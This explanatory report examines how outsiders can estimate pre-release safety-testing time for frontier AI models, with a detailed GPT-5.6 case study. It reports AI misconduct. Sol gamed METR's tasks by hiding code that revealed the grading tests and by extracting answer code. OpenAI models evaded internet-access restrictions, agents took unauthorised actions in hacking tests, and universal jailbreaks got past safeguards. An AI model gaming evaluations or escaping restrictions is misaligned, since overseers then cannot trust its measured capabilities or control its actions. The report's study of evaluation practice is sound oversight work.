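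One outside test was absent, but that does not mean Anthropic released the model untested. eWeek describes an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had therefore tested Mythos 5.1 by 10 September, when the article appeared. An outsider would need a date from the system card to confirm that the test came before the launch.

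There is also no public sign that Anthropic was required to have the British institute test the model. The institute's work with Anthropic has been voluntary, and the EU's code requires qualified independent evaluators but doesn't name any. On present evidence, Anthropic was allowed to omit the test. The test would count as skipped if Anthropic had promised in writing to give the institute every new model. It will count as deferred if Anthropic gives the institute access later.

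Anthropic hasn't explained the decision. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some outside hacking evaluations. The US government had also temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June. Either could be the reason, rather than a lack of time.

The institute can still find problems in the released model, but as eWeek points out, it lost the chance to find them while Anthropic could change the safeguards before launch. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that only the previous week the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so it was evidently able to do such work around then.

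### Weighing the evidence in numbers

When the label is unknown, an outsider can still estimate how likely a skip is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds of a skip = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence after a skip ÷ chance of seeing it if testing happened)

As an invented example, suppose that before looking at a launch, an outsider sees a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the company skipped a particular required test. The model then launches without a system card. If a missing card is four times as likely when the company skipped the test as when it ran it, the odds of a skip rise to 4 to 9, or about 31%, so it is still more likely that the company ran the test.

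Later, an outside evaluator publishes a report on the same test, covering the released checkpoint and giving dates from before the launch. If such a report is twenty times more likely when testing happened than when it was skipped, the odds that it was skipped fall from 4:9 to 4:180, a probability of about 2%. Some doubt remains because the evaluator could have mistaken the checkpoint or the date.

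The same calculation works with counts. Out of 10,000 such launches, 1,000 involve a skipped evaluation and 9,000 don't. If the card is missing in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, 400 of the 1,300 launches without a card, or 31%, involve a skip. If 2% of those 400 and 40% of the other 900 also have an evaluator's report, 8 of the remaining 368 launches, or about 2%, involve a skip.

The starting probability affects the answer as much as the evidence does.

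| Starting probability of a skip | After the missing card | After the evaluator's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 31% | 2% |
| 50% | 80% | 17% |

Two people can agree about every fact of a launch and still disagree about whether the company skipped a test, because one of them trusted it less to begin with. It helps if both state how likely they thought a skipped test was before they saw the evidence. A report also has to concern the test in question. An evaluator's report on hacking tests, for example, should hardly change the estimated probability that the company skipped its biology tests.

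The most common mistake with this method is probably to count one piece of evidence several times. If five news sites report the same missing card and an outsider multiplies the odds by four for each report, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9, a probability of 99%. But the five articles describe one fact, so the outsider should multiply only once, which gives 31%. The Financial Times' April 2025 report on OpenAI's shorter testing is easy to overcount because many other outlets retold it.

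Other overlaps are harder to notice. If a company normally publishes its evaluators' findings inside the system card, a missing card also means missing findings, so the missing findings add no further evidence. Reassuring evidence can overlap too, as when an evaluator's report and a paragraph in the card describe the same two days of work. Before multiplying the odds again, the outsider should ask how much more likely the new item is if the evaluation was skipped than if it was fast, given everything already counted. If it is equally likely either way, the odds should not change.

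## How much testing time is enough

An outsider who has worked out that evaluators had seven days with a model can judge whether that is short by comparing it with a recommended length. The researcher Toby Shevlane, quoted by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, has suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum length for testing before release, including the time that outsiders have access.

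The three figures now available for testing time come from the EU's code of practice, the US executive order of June 2026, and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025.

| Yardstick | Length | Whose time it counts | When the clock starts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days, given as an example | The developer's own testers and outside evaluators | Not specified | Companies that sign its safety chapter |
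| AEF-1 | Probably 20 business days, as often necessary | Outside evaluators | Presumably at first working access | Evaluators that adopt it |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days | Government testers | When officials get the model, before release | Nobody, because companies choose whether to take part |

### What the three figures mean

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires that testers have enough time for the risk they are studying and the method they are using, with allowance for how new the method is. It gives 20 days as an example of what is appropriate in most cases. Charnock and colleagues overstate this when they at one point call the 20 days a requirement. A company could defend ten days for a familiar automated test, and a new kind of test might need more than 20.

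The example appears in a passage about all evaluation teams, so it covers the developer's own staff. A later passage gives outside evaluators adequate time on the same terms. Neither passage specifies when the period starts. It is meant to cover designing tests as well as running and analysing them, so a company could argue that the period began before the evaluators received the model. For GPT-5, whether METR had the full 20 business days depends on a difference of three business days in how long it kept its access. The code also exempts from these rules the lighter tests that companies run during development.

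Signing the code is voluntary, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have obligations of this kind. The code's figure for testing time could still be adopted more widely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter may indicate what the world will come to expect of developers.

Version 1 of AEF-1 is dated 4 December 2025, according to the reference list of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Its many authors include Beth Barnes of METR. Evaluators know best how long their work takes, but they also benefit from longer access, so a company may reasonably treat their figure as an opening position in a negotiation.

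The 20 days attributed to AEF-1 come from NPR's account of SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra, which mentioned a voluntary standard but didn't explicitly link it to AEF-1. The standard is probably AEF-1, because SecureBio describes its own rules as an expansion of it. The standard didn't require OpenAI to provide 20 days, and SecureBio went ahead with four. An evaluator that wants to hold a company to the standard can refuse the work or disclose the shortfall, and SecureBio disclosed it.

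The American figure is a maximum, so officials could have a model for only a single day. If the 30 days are calendar days, they contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest American window is about the same as the European example. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check how much of that time officials use.

An older figure from evaluators is also close to a month. METR (2024) wanted a small team to be able to run its tests for dangerous autonomous behaviour in around a month, on a budget of a few million dollars. METR listed this as a practical target, alongside keeping the tests cheap compared with training a model, so it doesn't show that testers find little of importance after the first month.

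### A week, three weeks and longer

Charnock and colleagues give the fullest account of what evaluators can do with different amounts of time. With one to three weeks, they can try basic prompts, attack the model with known methods and run public benchmarks. They often find only the obvious weaknesses and get only a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software that lets the model use tools properly, or repeat tests that failed.

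Within that range, a week is enough mainly to run tests that already exist. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was enough to compare it with the previous model. Apollo Research would have needed much more time to replace the tests that the model kept recognising.

Three weeks allow more testing, but evaluators still run out of time for new methods and repeat runs, according to Charnock and colleagues, who cite METR's report on its three-week evaluation of o3 and o4-mini.

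With 20 business days or more, evaluators can write tests for the particular model, fix them when they break and run them often enough to trust the numbers. Repetition matters most when a result is close to a danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a set of tasks, and a model solves 20 out of 50. If each attempt is independent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way:

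1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

If a model succeeds in 40% of 50 attempts, the margin of error is 14 points. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 54%, so the evaluator can't tell whether it is below the threshold. Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts. With 200 attempts and the same 40% success rate, the margin falls to 7 points and the whole range, 33–47%, is below the threshold.

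Charnock and colleagues expect longer evaluations to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers. Fewer false alarms would give a company some reason of its own to want longer evaluations.

Deeper access can also give evaluators a firmer answer. They can reach the same confidence with fewer attempts if a company lets them see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. But evaluators usually need extra time to use deeper access, and a team with one week is unlikely to get through a thick file of internal documents. Team size matters too. Charnock and colleagues assume the same staffing for every length of window, which is sensible for comparing windows but not evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world, so it can probably do more in a week than a small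 nonprofit can.

The paper said in January 2026 that no leading company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI had already reported more than five weeks for Grok 4, but outsiders can't check that figure, so the paper's claim may still be right about the time they can verify.

### How findings might grow with time

This account of short and long windows is based on published company practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. It's plausible and comes from people who know the field, but it isn't based on an experiment that gave similar teams different amounts of time with the same model, so it can't show how much a fourth week adds to the first three.

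A simple invented case shows why the answer depends on which problems matter. Suppose a model has ten obvious flaws and ten subtle ones. Each working day, testers have a 30% chance of finding any obvious flaw they haven't yet found and a 3% chance of finding any subtle one. After t days, the expected number of flaws found is:

10 × (1 − 0.7^t) + 10 × (1 − 0.97^t)

| Working days | Obvious flaws found | Subtle flaws found |
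|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

A company could argue that the fourth week was hardly worth delaying a launch, since it turned up only about one more flaw. A critic could reply that more than half of the subtle flaws still remained at the end of it. Both would be right, because how much testing is enough depends on how serious the subtle flaws are. If one of them lets a novice get real help with a weapon, 20 days is too short, but if all of them are trivial, five days may be plenty.

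Real testing is messier, because testers learn as they go, which raises their chances of finding a flaw, and the developer's fixes can introduce new flaws. But evaluators could make it much easier to study how much time is enough by publishing the day they made each finding. If most findings came in the first few days and few came later, that would be some evidence that a longer testing window would have added little, though the evidence would be weak if the testers had run the same kind of test throughout.

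Testers reportedly found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, which suggests that late discoveries happen, but the report comes from one anonymous source.

### Why companies resist longer windows

Microsoft made one of the clearest objections in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page paper opposing a draft rule that would require developers to give outside evaluators, on request, sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. The paper has no named author, but the German parliament's lobby register lists Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the filer. The register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that the company sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025.

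Microsoft argued that the rule went far beyond existing practice, in which companies give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality conditions. It wanted the code to recognise outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research, responsible disclosure of flaws, and bug bounties. It also opposed requiring developers to commit a fixed percentage of their engineering hours, because this could lock in current methods and discourage automation.

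That last point is strong, since counting hours rewards slow work. The preference for scrutiny after release is harder to defend for the worst risks. A bug bounty can bring in far more people than any evaluator employs, but by then the public has the model. Microsoft was also objecting to the second draft of the code. Under the final version, outside evaluators are still promised adequate time, but companies are to take security risks into account when they grant deeper access. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to give government testers its models before deployment, so it can't have been objecting to early access as such.

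Other developers prefer to decide case by case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessments as a complement to internal teams, for use "where appropriate". This flexibility suits small updates, but it also lets a company decide against a long assessment because the timing is inconvenient.

Charnock and colleagues take the companies' practical difficulties seriously. The developer's staff have to supervise a longer evaluation, answer questions and maintain the evaluators' access, and the people who can do this are often busy with the launch. A permanent contact person and standard terms would reduce some of this work.

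Evaluators have their own limits. By early 2026 Anthropic was releasing a model every 29 days on average and OpenAI one every 35. A window of 20 business days lasts about 28 calendar days. An evaluator that tested every one of these models for that long would be working on nearly two at any time:

28 ÷ 29 + 28 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.8

The figure is 0.4 with one-week windows. METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 partly because it lacked capacity, so a rule that quadrupled the length of each evaluation could lead evaluators to test fewer models unless they hired more people.

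The access that makes testing useful also creates security risks. Evaluators may receive a version of the model that rarely refuses, or learn how to get past its filters. They could leak or misuse either, or carry a company's methods to a rival that also hires them. The risk depends more on how deep the access is than on how long it lasts. Companies can reduce it with accounts that expire, records of what evaluators do, and connections that let them study a model without obtaining a copy. Other industries routinely use such precautions.

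The objection that models keep changing is harder to answer. If evaluators start four weeks before launch and the developer keeps improving the model, their results could apply to a version that nobody will use. Freezing the model for those four weeks keeps the results valid but delays the launch. For tests of capabilities, a company can avoid much of this problem by giving evaluators an early checkpoint for the slow work and the final one for a few days to confirm the results. Anthropic did much the same in its own biology trials for Opus 4.6.

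### Danger before the release date

All of these yardsticks treat release, or a date shortly before it, as the point by which testing should be complete. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this approach is wrong for AI. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them because the danger is mainly to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

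METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Someone could steal the model and misuse it. Employees could use it for harmful purposes. The model could also pursue unintended goals, possibly even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Testing just before launch comes too late for the last two and does little about theft. A company can withdraw a released model or stop its staff from using it, but thieves can still take the model as long as it exists.

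METR therefore recommended that companies test models for dangerous capabilities before staff use them widely, forecast what the next model will be able to do, and put more effort into security and monitoring. It still supported testing before release, which it called likely necessary for responsible development but not sufficient.

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the argument well, because OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing. Longer testing before launch would not have prevented the attack, and it can add to the danger if the testing environment isn't secure.

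The release date is still a sensible deadline for tests of some risks, such as help with biological weapons. A release gives access to millions of people whom the company can't vet, while its staff are few and easier to watch. METR's case for an earlier deadline is strongest for models that can act on their own, since a company may run thousands of copies of such a model long before any customer uses it.

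An estimate of testing time can change a lot depending on whether the deadline is public release or internal deployment. Larkfield, the invented developer, ran its first dangerous-capability tests on Heron on 2 March and released the model 91 days later, on 1 June. Suppose its staff began using Heron for their everyday work on 20 April. Only 49 of those days came before this internal deployment. The outside evaluator got the model on 18 May, two weeks before public release but four weeks after internal deployment, so by METR's standard Heron had no outside testing in time.

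Outsiders usually can't make this calculation for a real model, because companies rarely announce when their staff start using one. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to research future ones is a partial exception, though it isn't clear from press reports how much of that time Anthropic must spend on testing.

### Assessments that don't follow launches

If the danger is continuous, it makes sense to check for it at regular intervals. METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report was periodic and did not coincide with a particular launch. Illinois's SB 315 similarly requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The audit examines how a company manages its risks and need not include a test of any new model.

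Some evaluators now work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack.

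The two trials show that the number of days alone is a poor guide to what testing can accomplish. At Anthropic, one person with good access and a narrow task produced new findings in about 15 working days. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More time would have helped them get through the material, but it wouldn't have given them the access they lacked.

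The chief executives of both companies then committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement. Evaluators have been embedded at both companies since autumn 2026 for work meant to last months. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and meat inspectors have long worked on site in this way.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes, because models and internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits. A continuous presence also lets evaluators check whether a fix still works months later. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews as an interim measure, provided the reviews last as long as the evaluators need.

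Embedding evaluators in a company's office also has drawbacks. They will come across secrets unrelated to their work, and companies worry that they may uncover something embarrassing or illegal. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also become less willing to criticise them, though clear rights to publish should help.

Release dates are a less reliable guide to testing time when outside evaluators work at a company for months. An evaluator that already knows the company's systems and has its tools working may need only a few days with a new model, so a short window before launch would be much less worrying than the same window for a newcomer. Conversely, a company could truthfully announce that outsiders had been on site for six months before a launch, even if they had spent all six studying its monitoring software and had never tested the new model's knowledge of biology.

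Reports will also no longer correspond to individual launches. At Anthropic's pace in early 2026, a quarterly report would cover about three new models. If an evaluator publishes nothing on launch day, it may have done no work on the model, or its findings may appear two months later. An outsider could count that work as testing for a particular launch only if the report named the version the evaluators examined and the dates they had it.

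## One launch assessed from start to finish: GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two steps in the summer of 2026 and published a system card for each, so outsiders can see which tests it reported at first and which it added 13 days later. The family consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Most outside evaluators tested only Sol.

In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna under the same names. It published a separate card for them, where it distinguishes the versions by month. An estimate for the original launch has to leave out the August results.

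### Which day counts as the release

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, announced a limited preview for trusted partners at the US government's request. The partners were around 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI set the public launch for that Thursday and said it was already expanding the preview worldwide. General availability began on 9 July and spread gradually over 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

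The only exact start date for outside testing is 3 June, when four private red-teaming firms got access. The date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the later of the two cards. The business-day counts in the table exclude weekends, two US public holidays and the release day.

| Date treated as the release | Who got the model | Calendar days after 3 June | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
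| 26 June | About 20 companies | 23 | 16 |
| 7 July | More preview users worldwide | 34 | 22 |
| 9 July | The public | 36 | 24 |

The EU code's example of 20 business days falls between the first row and the second. A critic can therefore count to the preview and report that the firms had less time than that, while OpenAI can count to general availability and report that they had more. An estimate should give both dates, because releasing a model to 20 companies with government approval is much less risky than releasing it to the general public.

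A few customers had the model even earlier. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」一般提供開始、AI活用を次の段階へ 「Fable 5」との違いは?* (2026) includes an 8 July post by Pietro Schirano, chief executive of MagicPath AI, who wrote that he had been testing the model "for months" and hadn't needed to check his code for two months. If this is literally true, he had a working version by about 8 May, almost four weeks before the red-teaming firms got theirs. Another early user had it for about a month. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), a third mentions losing access for a time, so these trials weren't necessarily continuous.

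The customers were trying out a product, possibly in a different version, and few people would call a private trial a release. Their posts, like a confirmed sighting, show only that some version of GPT-5.6 existed in the spring.

### What OpenAI and METR disclosed about time

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, and METR published its report on Sol the same day. The table lists the statements in the cards, announcements and report that are relevant to the length of testing.

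| Statement | Where | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Four red-teaming firms had access from 3 June | OpenAI, final card | An exact start |
| Their testing lasted more than a month | OpenAI, final card | It continued past 3 July |
| "Multiple weeks" of pressure-testing and hardening | OpenAI, 26 June | At least two weeks, without dates |
| "Most extensive evaluation period yet" | OpenAI, 9 July | No length |
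| An "internal testing period" | OpenAI, 9 July | Staff used the model before its public launch |
| Hacking research campaigns lasting several days | OpenAI, both cards | At least two days for one test |
| The May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro, a hacking benchmark | OpenAI, both cards | That test presumably began in May or later |
| Corrected charts, 27 June | OpenAI, final card | No new test |
| New prompt-injection results, 3 August | OpenAI, final card | Published 25 days after general availability |
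| No access dates | METR | Nothing about length |

A launch-day copy of the final card already contains the 3 June date, so OpenAI didn't add it later in response to criticism.

"Most extensive" probably refers to the amount of testing, including more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks. If it refers to length, the published dates don't support the claim. Red teamers had access to GPT-4o for at least 64 days before launch, compared with 36 days for the four firms with access to GPT-5.6.

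### Who tested which version

| Tester | Version of Sol | Subject | Start of access | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints and a "railfree" version | Biology | Not given | Both |
| Irregular | Not specified | Hacking | Not given | Both |
| METR | Final checkpoint and a railfree version | Working without human help | Not given | Both |
| Apollo Research | Not specified | Deception and sabotage | Not given | Both |
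| Four private firms | Not specified | Getting past the safeguards | 3 June | Final only |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not specified | Hacking, sabotage, monitoring and safeguards | Not given | Final only |

A railfree version is one with reduced safeguards. SecureBio's own report mentions a "representative launch candidate", which may be one of the two checkpoints in the card. Only METR is on record as having tested the final checkpoint.

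The evaluators had unusually deep access. METR could read the model's raw reasoning and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. The four firms used a connection that behaved like the finished product but also showed them the conversation monitor's reasoning and how its filters had labelled each attempt. The British institute had all this and the exact wording of the policies behind the filters. A real attacker would have none of it, so a day of this testing was probably worth more than a day of ordinary use.

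OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text. METR says that both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that its conclusions didn't change. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

This doesn't explain the missing dates. METR published dates for GPT-5 and may simply have left them out this time. OpenAI's card summarizes METR's work but omits the review arrangement and all of METR's numerical estimates, so it is a poor substitute for the report.

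### The range for each type of test

The four firms provide the best range. Their testing lasted more than a month, or at least 31 days, and the card describing it came out on 9 July. The firms therefore tested for 31 to 36 days and must have begun by 8 June. When the preview started, they had been testing for 18 to 23 days. These figures describe the group, and any one firm may have tested for less time.

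The material used in two of OpenAI's own tests shows how early they could have started. OpenAI's simulation of Sol's release used conversations from GPT-5.5, a model it announced on 23 April, according to Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The simulation can't have started before those conversations took place. Likewise, the test that used the benchmark from May can't have started before that month. Both sets of results are in the preview card, so OpenAI had finished the two tests by 26 June.

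The table applies the formula for the shortest and longest possible periods. Blank cells mean that the evidence sets no limit.

| Test | Earliest start | Counted up to | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by four private firms | 3 June | 9 July | 31–36 |
| Simulation with GPT-5.5 conversations | 23 April | 26 June | 0–64 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1 May | 26 June | 0–56 |
| OpenAI's long hacking research test | | 26 June | 2 or more |
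| OpenAI's pressure-testing of safeguards | | 26 June | 14 or more |
| SecureBio, Irregular, METR and Apollo | | 26 June | |
| UK AI Security Institute | | 9 July | |
| All safety testing together | | 9 July | 31 or more |

The last row has no upper limit because OpenAI hasn't published the date of its first safety test. It also hasn't said when its staff began using the model. They evidently did so before the preview, since one test in the preview card reuses their coding sessions with a "pre-final version" of Sol.

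Neither card contains evidence of a skipped test, under the procedure for telling a fast evaluation from a skipped one. OpenAI did reuse one important result, ruling out the highest level of hacking danger for Terra and Luna because Sol hadn't reached it. That is reasonable, since both smaller models scored lower than Sol on a simpler hacking test. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in another hacking benchmark, but it blamed technical problems rather than the schedule.

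The prompt-injection results of 3 August are harder to label, because OpenAI may have run the test before the launch and published the results late, or put off the test until after the launch.

### What changed between the two cards

The final card has new sections on the four firms and on the British institute's work, but that doesn't show that these testers started after 26 June. The firms had already had access for 23 days by then, and the preview card had no section on them. The British institute may also have started before the preview. OpenAI calls the institute's hacking evaluation "pre-deployment", which in a staged release could mean before the preview or before the full release.

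The institute found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. While about 20 companies were using the model in preview, readers of the preview card had no access to this finding.

Most of the other results are identical in the two cards, including the sections on SecureBio, Irregular, METR and Apollo. Both cards also give the total for automated attacks as "over 700,000" GPU hours. That work was therefore complete before the preview, and the published figure excludes any automated attacks during the following 13 days. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model it released on 9 July was the same checkpoint as the preview. If it wasn't, the unchanged results were carried over from the preview checkpoint.

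One set of OpenAI's own measurements did change between the preview card and the final one. The share of dangerous cases that its monitoring system caught in the hacking test set fell from 81.6% to 80.6%. For users' requests alone, it rose from 71.6% to 74.9%. The biology figures stayed the same. OpenAI probably adjusted the hacking monitor and tested it again, so at least some internal testing took place between the two dates.

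The company also made two decisions about the safeguards, judging them sufficient "for the preview period" in June and for general availability in July. An outsider who treats 26 June as the end of testing would miss the July decision and the work behind it.

### Delay at the government's request

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release while the administration was still building its framework for testing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected to making such requests a long-term practice. DW describes the result as a postponed launch. OpenAI would probably have released the model to everyone on 26 June otherwise, in which case the request delayed the public launch by 13 days.

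Testing took up only part of the 13-day delay. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the US government's testing centre ran additional tests before the wide release, while technical experts from OpenAI stayed in Washington to answer questions. Those tests took place between 26 June and 7 July, so they lasted at most 11 calendar days, including two weekends and a public holiday. Some of that time went on meetings. The final card has no section on the centre's tests, so outsiders don't know what the centre found.

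Other testing continued during the delay. The four firms worked past 3 July, and OpenAI used feedback from its preview partners to adjust the safeguards. Altman said the company made "many changes" after talking to the administration, but Axios doesn't specify whether these were to the model, its safeguards or its release plan.

More than a third of the 36 days between the firms' first access and general availability came after the preview began. Without the government's request, the firms would probably have had 23 days at most. OpenAI can truthfully report more than a month of outside red teaming before the public launch, but that figure is weak evidence of how much time it would have chosen to give them.

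The extra days may have been useful. In every round of testing, the British institute found "universal jailbreaks" for hacking, ways past the safeguards that worked on many different requests, often within hours. OpenAI had worked to fix the reported ones by 9 July, though the institute expected further testing to find similar weaknesses. The card doesn't date the rounds, so outsiders can't tell how many of these fixes depended on the delay.

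### Why METR got no reliable measurement

METR tried to estimate Sol's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the final answer. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

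The result depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust, but it doesn't attribute the problem to OpenAI giving it too little time. Counting cheating as success instead of failure raises the estimate at least 24-fold. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but METR would still have to decide how to count the cheating.

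More time could have helped in other ways. METR had no data on several of the longest tasks after it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and extra attempts might have produced some without cheating. METR could also have built tasks that were harder to cheat on, or changed its instructions, which it believes can affect how often a model cheats. The British institute's experience supports that belief. In its hacking tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

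METR still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, so the evaluation did inform the assessment of risk. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, but also on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

The British institute needed only a few hours to prove that the safeguards could fail, because one working jailbreak is enough to show that. Measuring the limits of a model's ability, by contrast, requires tests that the model can't evade. An inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence of a short test unless the evaluator says that it ran out of time.

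### Wording the findings

The evidence on GPT-5.6 ranges from an exact date to nothing at all, and the wording of each finding should reflect that.

| Wording | When to use it | Example from GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| "Documented" | Someone who did or arranged the work gave the date | Four firms had access from 3 June |
| "At least" or "at most" | The limit follows from documented dates | The firms had at most 23 days before the preview |
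| "Reported" | The claim comes from the press and has no public document behind it | The US testing centre ran additional tests |
| "Consistent with" | The evidence fits the claim but also fits others | "Multiple weeks" of pressure-testing is consistent with a start on 3 June |
| "Unknown" | No evidence sets a useful limit | How long METR had the model |

"Consistent with" is the easiest of these phrases to misuse, because readers tend to take it as mild confirmation. OpenAI's "multiple weeks" would fit a start in April as well as one in June, so it helps to name both possibilities in the same sentence.

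One group had 23 days of access to GPT-5.6 before OpenAI released a preview to about 20 companies. An outsider can't conclude from this that OpenAI gave the model only 23 days of safety testing before release, because that group's access wasn't the whole testing programme and the preview wasn't the only release.

A defensible version would be: "Four private red-teaming firms had access to GPT-5.6 for 23 days before its limited preview and 36 days before its public launch, but OpenAI has not disclosed when its own safety testing began." This is longer and works less well as a headline, but OpenAI could not dispute it on factual grounds.

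### Questions to put to OpenAI before publishing

1. When did OpenAI run its first dangerous-capability test on any version of GPT-5.6, and when did its staff start using the model for everyday work?
2. When did it finish the checkpoint it released on 26 June, and did it release the same one on 9 July?
3. On which dates did each named evaluator's access begin and end?
4. How many rounds of the British institute's safeguard testing took place before the preview?
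5. What public launch date had OpenAI planned before the government's request, and which tests would it have finished by then?
6. Did it run the prompt-injection test that it published on 3 August before or after the launch?
7. Did it ask any evaluator to leave dates out of a report?

The evaluators should get the third and seventh questions separately. If METR's access dates count as confidential, it might need OpenAI's permission to share them. A reply that it isn't allowed to share them would be worth publishing.
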